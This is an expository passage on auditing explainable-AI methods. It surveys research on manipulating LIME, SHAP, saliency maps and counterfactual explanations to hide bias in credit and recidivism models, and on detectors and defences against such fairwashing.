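For the model that reads ethnicity, averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

$$\phi_{\text{ethnicity}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{district}}=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

The other model gets 0 for ethnicity and 0.5 for district. Each explanation correctly identifies the feature that its model reads, which is what many auditors would want to know. But the whole difference between them comes from applicants who do not exist. Let $a$ be a model's answer to (1, 0) and $b$ its answer to (0, 1). For any model that treats the real applicants as these two do, the scores at (1, 1) are

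$$\phi_{\text{ethnicity}}=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{district}}=\frac{1-a+b}{4}$$

The credit given to ethnicity and district always adds up to 0.5, and only $a$ and $b$ determine how it is split. A bank could move all the credit from ethnicity to district by changing those two answers without any applicant noticing.

The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods concerned models that respond differently to small changes near a case, whereas these two models agree on every real case. Changing $a$ and $b$ may therefore not deceive anyone, since the changed model does use the district and its explanation reports that accurately. Showing that an explanation can be false about real decisions requires data in which the sensitive feature and the harmless one vary separately.

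### Models that decided by race and appeared not to

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) ran that experiment in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased model but must let customers and regulators query it, knowing that they may use LIME or SHAP to look for bias. In this scenario, the regulator queries the model that makes the decisions. Fairwashing, which means using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair, can also work by explaining a substitute model.

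The researchers used three public datasets:

- COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal histories and the risk scores that a commercial tool gave them.
- Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, which the models had to sort by whether violent crime was above the median.
- German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants.

Slack and colleagues first wrote a biased model for each dataset. The models for COMPAS and Communities and Crime decided by race alone, and the model for German Credit decided by gender alone. LIME and SHAP correctly ranked the sensitive feature first. The researchers then altered the models to keep the biased rule for inputs that looked real and use a harmless feature for inputs that looked artificial. On COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the harmless feature was an invented column unrelated to race. On German Credit, it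 was the size of the loan payments relative to income.

They tested the altered models on the tenth of each dataset that they had held back:

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that decided real cases | Race | Race | Gender |
| LIME no longer ranked it first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranked it first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Altered model matched the biased one (LIME version) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
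| Altered model matched the biased one (SHAP version) | 91% | 75% | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0 after the alteration, while its coefficient for the invented column went from 0.0 to 0.42. The defendant's race still determined the prediction, so the new explanation would have misled a regulator about the decision.

The results for LIME are as bad as they could be, because the explanations changed and the decisions did not. The results for SHAP are weaker than the ranking figures suggest. The 75% match on Communities and Crime means that one community in four was classified differently. In German Credit, 69% of the applicants are men, so a model that gave everyone the men's answer would match the gender rule in about 69% of cases. The 80% match is not far above that. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*,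 later repeated the manipulation and got closer matches for the SHAP versions with one harmless feature: 93% on COMPAS, 97% on Communities and Crime and 83% on German Credit. The 97% shows that such a model can match far more decisions on Communities and Crime than the earlier 75%.

SHAP was harder to mislead partly because its artificial inputs are more realistic. SHAP keeps some of the person's actual values and takes the rest from the baseline, while LIME adds random noise to numerical features. When Slack and colleagues plotted the COMPAS records alongside LIME's altered copies, the two groups lay in visibly different regions. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, the altered models distinguished artificial inputs from real cases with 99% accuracy for LIME but only 71% to 85% for SHAP, with both kinds of input weighted equally. Classifying an artificial input as real reveals the model's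 bias, and classifying a real person as artificial makes the model depart from the biased rule.

Slack and colleagues cite SHAP's completeness as another reason. When no single feature accounts for the difference between the prediction and the baseline average, SHAP tends to attribute it to several. In versions where two invented features together determined the answers to artificial inputs, race lost first place in SHAP's ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. LIME ranked the two invented features in the top two places almost every time.

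Making LIME's neighbourhood wider or narrower did not protect an auditor from misleading explanations, and neither did moderate changes to SHAP's baseline. Switching methods sometimes did. Models that Slack and colleagues had altered to distort LIME's explanations did not distort SHAP's, while those altered to distort SHAP's had mixed success with LIME's. An auditor who doesn't announce the method in advance therefore has some advantage, but can't rely on it, because a company can prepare for more than one method.

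### When a saliency map changes and the image barely does

A plain saliency map avoids artificial inputs, because it uses the slope of the model's output at the actual image. But the slope can change sharply over a distance in which the output hardly moves. Take a model that scores an image of two pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+1.5\,x_2+0.01\sin(100\,x_1)$$

The last term is a ripple that never adds or subtracts more than 0.01. Its slope is not small, though, because the ripple rises and falls quickly:

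$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=1+\cos(100\,x_1),\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=1.5$$

When the first pixel is black, the slopes are 2 and 1.5, and the map shows the first pixel as more important. Raising that pixel's brightness by 0.0157, about four steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, changes the slopes to 1 and 1.5, and the map now shows the second pixel as more important. The model's score changes by less than 0.03, which won't alter the decision unless the image was already close to the threshold.

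The same thing can happen in a large network. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H(x)\,\delta$$

where $\nabla f$ is the list of slopes that the map displays and $H$ measures how the slopes themselves change, in other words the curvature. How far the output moves depends on the slope in the direction of the change, while how far the map moves depends on the curvature. A network can be nearly flat in some direction and still curve strongly along it. Images have so many pixels, and so many possible directions of change, that such a direction need not be hard to find.

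This line of research began with *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019). According to Slack and colleagues, it showed that some explanation methods are highly sensitive to small changes in the input, even when the network's prediction stays the same. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed that they could give an image any saliency map they chose by altering the image in ways people cannot see.

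Anyone who can alter the image before it reaches the network can try to manipulate the explanation, including people outside the company that owns the model, such as the person who supplies the image. Even when nobody intends to mislead, a hospital that takes two almost identical scans and gets the same diagnosis with different explanation maps can't conclude that the network relied on different parts of the body.

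SmoothGrad removes the ripple in the two-pixel example by averaging over noisy copies. If the noise is wide compared with the ripple, the average slopes are close to 1 and 1.5 whether or not the first pixel has changed. This defends against manipulated images, but the noisy copies are artificial inputs, which the model's owner can exploit as with LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer report that Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022) tried to detect manipulated maps by comparing a network's explanations with those of an ensemble (35 networks in their experiments), and concluded that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject matter.

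### Checking for two sets of answers

If a model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones, its answers to them may look out of place among its answers to similar real cases. Carmichael and Scheirer built a detector on this idea. The auditor collects real cases, preferably ones the company has never seen, and records the model's answers to them. For any other input, the detector finds the nearest real cases and measures the typical distance to those with the same answer, $d_{\text{same}}$, and to those with the other answer, $d_{\text{other}}$. The input's score is

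$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

If neighbours with the same answer are at a distance of 1 and neighbours with the other answer are at a distance of 3, the score is 0.75, which is not suspicious. If the distances are reversed, the score is 0.25. The detector compares the scores of many artificial inputs with those of real cases and raises an alarm if the artificial inputs score lower by more than a set threshold.

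In tests on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used, the detector caught every altered model and raised no false alarms, but this depended on a well-chosen threshold. With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. With LIME, it had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because the unaltered COMPAS model showed a gap of 0.11 and the best-disguised altered model showed one of 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer worked out these ranges from models they knew to be altered or unaltered, whereas an auditor has to choose a threshold without knowing which kind a model is. The evidence for each explanation method also comes from only three unaltered models and five altered ones.

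The unaltered models show a gap because LIME's artificial inputs are so far from the data that even these models' outputs can look strange. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that a company has cheated.

Carmichael and Scheirer also offer a repair, which discards artificial inputs with abnormal answers, draws new ones until there are enough, and then runs LIME or SHAP. They measured how well an explanation's ranking matched the features the model used. For LIME on COMPAS, with one harmless feature, the score was 0.31 for an unaltered model, 0.23 for the altered one, and 0.30 after the repair. The repair nearly restored the original score in this case, and race or gender reappeared in the explanations on all three datasets.

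The detector needs realistic reference cases, which can be expensive to collect, although on COMPAS it lost little accuracy when it used only 10% of the training data. It also needs many queries, because its results became steady only above about 1,000 artificial inputs per case. The auditor may have to send these slowly to avoid alerting the company. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that manipulates its answers only occasionally, and they acknowledge that infrequent manipulation can be hard to detect.

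The detector can't help with the bank's two matching features either. The artificial applicant (1, 0) is one feature away from the real applicants at (0, 0) and from those at (1, 1). Because the distances are equal, the score is 0.5 whatever the model answers.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP fail in somewhat different ways, so perhaps an auditor should combine them. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) first repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. This is a useful check, though they reused much of the original code. They also confirmed that as an altered model gets better at recognising artificial inputs, LIME keeps working for a while and then fails abruptly, whereas SHAP starts to fail earlier but fails gradually.

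Chauhan and colleagues' method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. When an altered model was fairly poor at recognising artificial inputs, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8. As the models got better at recognising them, SHLIME failed too, but less suddenly than LIME. Chauhan and colleagues concede that they tested it only against models altered to mislead LIME or SHAP, not SHLIME itself. They call their results promising but say this gap prevents a fair comparison. They also did not test whether the combined scores explain ordinary models well.

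Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores also seems a poor way to combine evidence of bias. In the COMPAS case where LIME's coefficient for race fell to 0.0, the product for race would be zero even if SHAP had given race a large score. A product also hides direction, since two negative scores give a positive one. Chauhan and colleagues describe SHAP scores as lying between 0 and 1, but SHAP scores are often negative, as the refused applicant's income score of −18 shows. Reporting the LIME and SHAP scores side by side would be simpler and would let the auditor look into any disagreement.

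### Explaining recorded decisions without new queries

A more thorough defence is to stop asking the model about artificial inputs. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, do this with a method that needs only a record of real cases and the decisions the model made on them. It scores a feature by how much knowing its value helps to predict the decision. With $C(x)$ for the recorded decision, the method looks for functions $f_j$, one per feature, such that

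$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)$$

for any subset $J$ of the features. $G$ covers what one would predict while knowing nothing about the case, and $F$ turns the total into a probability where the decision is yes or no. To fit the functions, the method repeatedly hides a random selection of features and tries to predict the decision from the rest. The explanation of a single decision is then the list of values $f_j(x_j)$.

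Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb in ten experiments, using the same three datasets and the same kind of altered model. They used five set-ups, one on German Credit and two each on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, with either one or two invented columns. Each set-up had one model altered to mislead LIME and another to mislead SHAP. Rule of Thumb ranked race or gender first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them. LIME or SHAP did so in at most 5% of cases in every experiment but one, where a harmless feature still came first more often.

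Those figures for LIME and SHAP are worse than the original ones. In the original results, SHAP still ranked race first in 16% of COMPAS cases with one invented column, and in about a third with two. The difference, whatever its cause, doesn't affect the main comparison, because Rule of Thumb's advantage comes from its design. An altered model behaves harmlessly only on inputs that look artificial, and Rule of Thumb never sends it any.

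All ten experiments used models altered to mislead other methods, so they don't show how well Rule of Thumb works against a manipulator who expects it. Such a manipulator would gain nothing by changing the model's answers to artificial inputs, and would have to change some real decisions or tamper with the record. An auditor who gets the record from the company has to trust that it is complete.

Even when nobody is manipulating the explanation, the method can miss a rule that depends on a combination of features, because it gives each feature a separate function and adds the results. Suppose a bank refuses young women and older men and accepts everybody else, and the four groups are equally common. The bank refuses half of each sex and half of each age group, so neither age nor sex alone predicts its decisions, and neither does any sum of separate scores for the two. Rule of Thumb therefore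 gives both features zero, and an auditor who relied on it alone would miss that the model decides only by age and sex. Marginal SHAP, applied without manipulation to a refused young woman, gives each feature 0.25.

A feature can also predict a decision without causing it, and Rule of Thumb can even score features that the model never receives. In one experiment, Rawal and colleagues explained how a language model had filtered résumés. They included candidates' race, gender and political orientation among the features, although the model had seen only the résumé summaries. All three turned out to matter very little. Such scores help an auditor check whether decisions follow racial lines, but not whether the model uses race. In the example of the bank with matching features, the model that uses ethnicity and the one that uses district produce identical records, so Rule of Thumb must give both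 the same explanation.

### Keeping SHAP to realistic inputs

SHAP can also keep to real cases, in its conditional version. In the matching example, knowing that an applicant belongs to the minority settles that they live in the district, so SHAP never asks about (1, 0) or (0, 1). For both models, the average output is 0.5 with nothing known and 1 with either feature known, so that

$$\phi_{\text{ethnicity}}=\phi_{\text{district}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

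The loophole is closed because the answers $a$ and $b$ no longer appear anywhere, but each explanation now credits a feature its model never reads, as happened with household income.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes a condition called Dummy, which requires a feature to have a score of zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Conditional SHAP breaks this condition. Marginal SHAP satisfies it, but requires querying the model on impossible cases. The paper finds no fatal flaw in either version and argues that the choice should depend on the user's purpose. That advice is reasonable for a scientist studying their own model, but an auditor facing a company that may be hiding something has a harder choice, because marginal SHAP, the version that describes the model, is also the one the company can manipulate.

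The choice is easier for the models that Slack and colleagues altered. Their invented columns were unrelated to race, so knowing one of them reveals nothing about a real defendant's prediction. If conditional SHAP could be computed exactly for a model that sorts real defendants by race alone, the invented column would get a score of zero. Race might still not get all the credit, because each feature correlated with it gets a share, and the shares shrink as such features accumulate. If ethnicity and nine other columns always matched, each would get 0.05 instead of the 0.5 that ethnicity would get alone. An auditor can recover the 0.5 by adding up the scores of correlated features, but that total doesn't separate ethnicity from the rest.

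Computing conditional scores is also difficult. The calculation depends on which feature values occur together, and when there are many features, few real cases match any given combination. One solution is to train a second model to estimate the missing averages, but *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues that training it can be even harder than training the model being explained. Errors in the second model then become errors in the explanation.

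A less demanding approach is to exclude inputs that break known rules. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) applied it to systems that look for attacks in network traffic, in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. In traffic data, a maximum cannot be smaller than the corresponding average, and certain markers can occur only under one communication protocol. They adapted LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods to respect such rules, though some of the adapted methods may still query the system with inputs that break them.

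The adaptation made LIME appear less reliable. In six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary LIME picked the same top features on every run. In those six, the adapted version's choices overlapped between runs by only 0.575 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. The adaptation changed both the way LIME draws its artificial inputs and the repair of rule-breaking ones, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Still, it shows that an explanation can repeat perfectly because of the choice of artificial inputs.

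Faithfulness tests that replace the highest-scoring features can have the same problem, because the altered case may be as artificial as those LIME makes. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues used the adapted version of LIME, the result of such a test switched between positive and negative in five of the 12 comparisons. A model that detects artificial inputs could in principle influence both the explanation and the test used to check it.

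Rules do not exclude every unrealistic input, because an input can satisfy all of them and still look unlike any real traffic. A model could respond differently to such inputs, so that explanations based on them would still hide how it handles real traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave manipulation aimed at the explanations to future work, so their experiments don't show how much protection the rules would give.

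Their main theoretical result is that any explanation method that queries models only on valid inputs must give the same explanation for two models that give the same answers on all of those inputs. In the proof, both models give the same answer to the first query, so the second query is also the same, and so on until the method finishes.

By the theorem, an explanation method that queries the bank's two models only on real applicants must give both the same explanation, so an auditor can't use it to find out which one uses ethnicity. Any method that can distinguish them has to query (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the bank can choose the outputs. Adding more artificial inputs or using a better formula would not change this. To learn which feature the model uses without relying on those outputs, the auditor needs to inspect the model itself or wait until a minority applicant from outside the district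 applies for a loan.

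## How the choice of explanation method shapes what is reported

A bank that wants an innocent-looking explanation can leave its model unchanged and choose how to explain it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) identifies four choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the exact position of the model's decision boundary (which separates the cases it accepts from those it refuses), and the reference data used as a baseline. The company that made the decision usually makes these choices too, and the applicant sees only the outcome.

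### Four methods and one prediction

Bordt and colleagues trained a model on Adult Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census. The model used 12 facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, and it was 87% accurate. The researchers then explained one of its predictions with two versions of SHAP, with LIME, and with a method that turns counterfactuals from a program called DiCE into feature scores. One version of SHAP gave a large score to the person's age, while the DiCE method ranked capital gains first.

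Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) write in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that research indicates most developers settle disagreements between methods by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference.

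Explanation methods can disagree without one being right and the others wrong, even about a rule that everybody can read. The bank's one-line rule, for example, gives two points for every £1,000 of income, subtracts one for every £1,000 of card debt, and requires 68 points to pass. An applicant who earns £38,000 and owes £20,000 gets 56 points and fails. The average applicant, as before, earns £39,000 and owes £8,000.

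| Question | Income | Card debt |
|---|---|---|
| What would another £1,000 do? | +2 points | −1 point |
| How much does it contribute, compared with the average applicant? | −2 points | −12 points |
| What change would be enough on its own? | £6,000 more | £12,000 less |

A gradient gives the top row, where income looks more important. SHAP gives the middle row, where debt looks like almost the whole reason for the refusal. A counterfactual could use either entry in the bottom row. All of these are correct, and studying the model further would not show which is the real reason, because each row is the answer to a different question. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, where an algorithm sorts data into groups and nothing in the data establishes which of two groupings is more correct. They accept that tests can rule out methods that ignore the model altogether, but many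 plausible methods pass those tests.

### Settings and reference data

After choosing a method, a provider still has to choose its settings. LIME's scores depend on the width of its neighbourhood and the number of altered copies of the input it makes, and a counterfactual depends on how the method measures distance. Researchers have proposed principled ways to set LIME's neighbourhood, which could remove some of this freedom. Some methods are also partly random, and Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider could rerun such a method until it produced a convenient answer.

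The reference data can matter more than any setting. Bordt and colleagues built a toy dataset with two population groups and used marginal SHAP to explain one person's result twice, first with only the person's own group as the baseline and then with the entire dataset. Changing the baseline moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other, although the model and the person were the same.

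The choice of baseline can hide discrimination completely. Suppose a bank's model refuses every woman and accepts every man. If the bank explains a woman's refusal by comparing her with other women, replacing her gender with a value from the baseline never changes it, so marginal SHAP gives gender a score of exactly zero. If the baseline is all applicants, half of them men, gender gets a score of 0.5, which is the entire difference between her result and the average. Comparing a woman with other women sounds reasonable, and a reader who sees only the zero cannot tell that the model discriminates.

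### Two good models with different explanations

Even with the method, settings and baseline fixed, a company can change the explanation by choosing a different model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on records of diabetes patients to predict whether the disease would progress by more than the median amount within a year. The models were 71% and 74% accurate and agreed on 94% of their predictions. For one patient on whom they agreed, the SHAP scores still differed noticeably between the two models.

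Both explanations may be accurate, but a company with two comparably accurate models can choose the one whose explanations look better. An inspector might find the code in the models that Slack and colleagues altered, but here would find only a choice between two ordinary models.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. It found that explanations of models with identical predictions highlighted different features in more than a third of cases. It attributes this mainly to differences in model type, such as linear versus tree-based.

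Bordt and colleagues also compared two classifiers on a breast cancer dataset, one trained properly (96% accurate) and one trained on random labels (36% accurate). The classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. However, the charts rescale each explanation so that the sizes of its scores add up to 1, which removes any difference in overall size. The pattern of scores can therefore look equally sensible for a useless model, but the raw scores might have distinguished the two.

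Counterfactuals depend on the model as well. On the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person from a boosted-tree model. Fewer than half of them also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. An applicant who spends a year following a bank's advice could therefore be refused again if the bank has replaced its model in the meantime.

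### More than one change would have been enough

A single model can yield many different counterfactuals for the same person. With a common type of black box, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit dataset, which has only 20 features. Goethals and colleagues give the example of one refused applicant in the Australian Credit dataset. One algorithm's counterfactual changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another's changed only their other investments, and a third's changed all 14 features, including sex.

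Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. That is true of this applicant, but four of the features, including sex, appear only in the counterfactual that changes every feature. An auditor could fairly reject that counterfactual, because a counterfactual is supposed to be a small change. The choice between the bank account and the investments is harder to criticise, because changing either one alone would have changed the decision.

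Picking among valid counterfactuals can also keep a damaging one out of sight. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking as reporting a counterfactual that is not the best available under the provider's own ranking rule. In one of their invented examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. These are two of the changes that would have got her accepted:

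| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Option B | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank prefers to change as few features as possible, it must report option A, which suggests that gender affects its decisions. If it prefers the shortest distance, it can report option B and leave gender out. This distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, after rescaling each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1. The example uses an income range of €10,000. If the bank had used a range of €20,000 instead, the distances would be 1.011 for A and 1.021 for B, making A the shorter one. Each of these rules is defensible, so a bank that chooses its rule after seeing the options can hide the role of gender and still say it followed a rule.

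### Fixing the question in advance

Some readers may object that comparing these methods is unfair because they were designed to measure different things. Bordt and colleagues reply that this is their point, since the provider chooses what to measure. More reassuringly, Sarpong and Commey argue that two methods that calculate different quantities should be expected to disagree, and that their disagreement is not evidence that either is unreliable. They propose first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat unknown features, and then measuring each method's approximation error. They would report a real disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks.

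*XALIGN* (2026) reports a different view, that people should treat disagreement between explanations as a source of insight into the model. The two views can be reconciled. In the loan example, the gradient and the SHAP score together show that income counts for more per pound than debt, but that this applicant's debt is unusually high. This is useful if the reader understands what each number measures.

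Specifying the question settles many disputes. If a regulator asks why an applicant got fewer points than the average applicant, only the middle row of the bank's table answers that. Fixing the baseline stops a bank from comparing women only with other women. Disagreement caused by too few random samples shrinks as more are taken.

Explanations of the same general kind can still disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) traces these disagreements to how each method handles dependent features and feature interactions. A rule that only requires SHAP therefore lets the provider choose between the marginal and conditional versions.

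Explanations can disagree for other reasons even when the question is exact. The answer can differ between two equally accurate models, because the question is about whichever model the bank deployed. And "What change would have been enough?" has many true answers, so someone also has to set a rule for choosing among them.

Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor can check such a rule. They trained a random forest on Adult Income and ran DiCE with ten random seeds, which gave ten candidate counterfactuals for each person. An imaginary provider claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, but avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Its choices were consistent with that claim for all of the first ten people, but inconsistent for eight of the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would find no inconsistency about 43% of the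 time, and would need to check 36 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

That calculation assumes the auditor has the model, the method, the seeds and the ranking rule. Without the seeds, chance variation can hide the manipulation. When Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds and averaged the results over 500 people, the runs that never changed sensitive features changed fewer features overall than their unrestricted counterparts in 25 of 100 paired comparisons. An auditor who sees only the finished explanations can almost never tell whether they were deliberately selected or arose by chance.

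An auditor with full access to the stated procedure still cannot see runs that the provider tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standardisation and reproducibility more than detection afterwards. If the auditor chooses the ranking rule and the seed after the bank has committed to a model, the bank can no longer choose among explanations of that model, although it could still have chosen the model with its explanations in mind.

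### Fairwashing with a substitute model

A common way to explain a whole model, rather than one decision, is to train a second model, simple enough to read, to imitate the black box. Its quality is usually measured by agreement, the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term, showed that the second model can agree closely with an unfair black box and yet look much fairer.

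To measure unfairness, they used the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions:

$$U=\bigl|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\bigr|$$

where $\hat y=1$ is the favourable prediction and $s$ marks the group. Suppose a bank has 800 male applicants and 200 female ones, and its black box approves 480 of the men (60%) and 80 of the women (40%). Its unfairness is 0.20. Now take a substitute that approves the same people plus another 40 women. It approves 60% of each group, so its unfairness is zero, but it agrees with the black box about 960 of the 1,000 applicants.

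An agreement rate of 96% sounds like a guarantee of accuracy, but the missing 4% is the entire discrimination. In general, if the smaller group makes up a share $q$ of all cases, a substitute can't reduce the unfairness by an amount $r$ without disagreeing about at least

$$1-\text{agreement}\;\ge\; q\,r$$

of them. Here that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the less agreement it costs to hide what happens to it.

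Aïvodji and colleagues tried this with two real datasets, using random forests as the black boxes and short lists of if-then rules as the substitutes. From the substitutes that were at most half as unfair as the black box, they picked the one with the highest agreement:

| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 32,561 | 6,167 |
| Groups compared by | Gender | Race |
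| Unfairness of the black box | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the substitute | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Agreement | 90.8% | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by their influence placed gender second for the Adult Income black box and last for its substitute. On ProPublica Recidivism, race fell from fifth for the black box to thirteenth for the substitute.

The recidivism result is less worrying than the Adult Income result, because rules that contradict one in four of the black box's predictions are easy to challenge. On Adult Income, the substitute disagreed with the black box in 9.2% of cases. Reducing the unfairness from 0.13 to 0.058 would have required disagreement in at most 3.6% of cases, the figure for groups of equal size. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from compressing a random forest into a few rules, which an honest explanation would also have to do.

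They also produced explanations for individuals. For every refused woman they considered in Adult Income, they found a set of rules that gave her the same outcome and showed no unfairness among the people most similar to her. This test was easy to pass, since a rule that refuses everybody also matches her refusal and treats both groups identically. The result is therefore less serious than it sounds next to the group result, and is better evidence that matching a single outcome is far too weak a standard for an explanation.

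### New people, new models and the room for fairwashing

A substitute that a company has tailored to one set of complainants can also work on other people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets, four kinds of black box and four measures of unfairness. Their logistic-regression substitutes were less than half as unfair as the black boxes and agreed with them more than 92% of the time on Adult Income, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on the accounts of Taiwanese credit-card users. The substitutes achieved similar combinations of agreement and unfairness on people outside the group they were built for.

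The COMPAS figures are more alarming than those for the credit-card data. The black boxes for the credit-card data had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04, so there was little to hide. On COMPAS, unfairness ranged from 0.14 to 0.31 depending on the model and the measure, so halving it was a real deception. Agreement was also lowest on COMPAS.

The substitutes often matched other black boxes too. In the example that Aïvodji and colleagues highlight, a substitute for a neural network on Adult Income agreed with it in 95% of cases, and with three other kinds of model in 93% to 95%. A company could then update its model and keep the old explanation. But the experimenters had capped the substitute's unfairness at 0.05, and the neural network itself scored 0.06 on the same measure, so there was little unfairness for this substitute to hide. With some other combinations of model and fairness limit,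 the substitute did not match other models well. The evidence suggests only that an auditor shouldn't count on a model update to expose an old deception.

Since agreement can't reveal fairwashing, the 2021 paper proposes measuring how much room there is for it. The method takes all the substitutes of a given type that reach a chosen level of agreement and finds the range of their unfairness. With $L(e)$ for the error of substitute $e$ in imitating the black box, and $v$ for the largest error allowed, the bottom of the range is

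$$\min_{e}\;U(e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(e)\le v$$

A company can't make its black box look much fairer if even the fairest-looking substitute is about as unfair. But if unfairness varies widely among the substitutes, the company can appear almost as fair as it likes. In the example with 1,000 applicants, substitutes that agree with the black box on at least 96% of decisions could have an unfairness anywhere from 0, by approving 40 more women, to 0.40, by refusing 40 more. Limiting the substitutes to readable models would narrow that range.

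Aïvodji and colleagues found a wider range on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits their finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income. A wide range means a company could have fairwashed its model, but doesn't show that it did. An auditor could use the range to judge how much to trust a reassuring explanation. To calculate it, the auditor needs the black box's outputs for a group of people, but not access to its inner workings.

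### Detecting a fairwashed substitute

The overall rate of agreement doesn't show how disagreements are distributed between groups. In the invented bank, the substitute matches the black box for every man but only 80% of the women. It approves a third of the 120 women whom the bank refused. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), built a detector based on this pattern. For each group, it counts how often the substitute approves people whom the black box approved and people whom it refused. It then measures how much these results differ between the two groups. A large difference suggests fairwashing.

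The detector doesn't need access to the black box, because the people who complain can supply their own details and the decisions they received, and the auditor runs the substitute on the same details. The auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to.

Some understatement of unfairness can occur without any dishonesty. Suppose a substitute approves a share $T$ of the people whom the black box approved and a share $F$ of those it refused, and that both shares are the same for men and women. If the black box approves a share $p$ of a group, the substitute approves

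$$Tp+F(1-p)=F+(T-F)\,p$$

so the difference between the groups shrinks by a factor of $T-F$. With $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.16. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that eliminating fairwashing completely is impossible when the black box is unfair. Their result holds for an imperfect substitute with equal error rates in both groups. A substitute that made different errors in each group could happen to reproduce the gap exactly, so "impossible" is too strong, but auditors should expect a simplified model to flatter the original somewhat.

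In experiments on COMPAS, Adult Income and the bank marketing data, the divergence could differ by more than 0.6 between honest and fairwashed substitutes. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested the case of a company that knows about the detector and tries to avoid it, and found that it could not get the apparent gap between groups below 10 percentage points. They regard this as defeating the purpose of fairwashing, but whether it does depends on the size of the original gap. The COMPAS black boxes in the 2021 experiments had gaps of 24 to 28 points, and reducing such a gap to just over 10 would still mislead a court badly.

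A substitute that passes the test may report the groups' approval rates reasonably well and still give the wrong reasons for them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make the broader claim that post-hoc methods, by their structure, cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. They base this on the limits of what observational data can show without causal assumptions, so the claim is most persuasive when an auditor has only records to work with.

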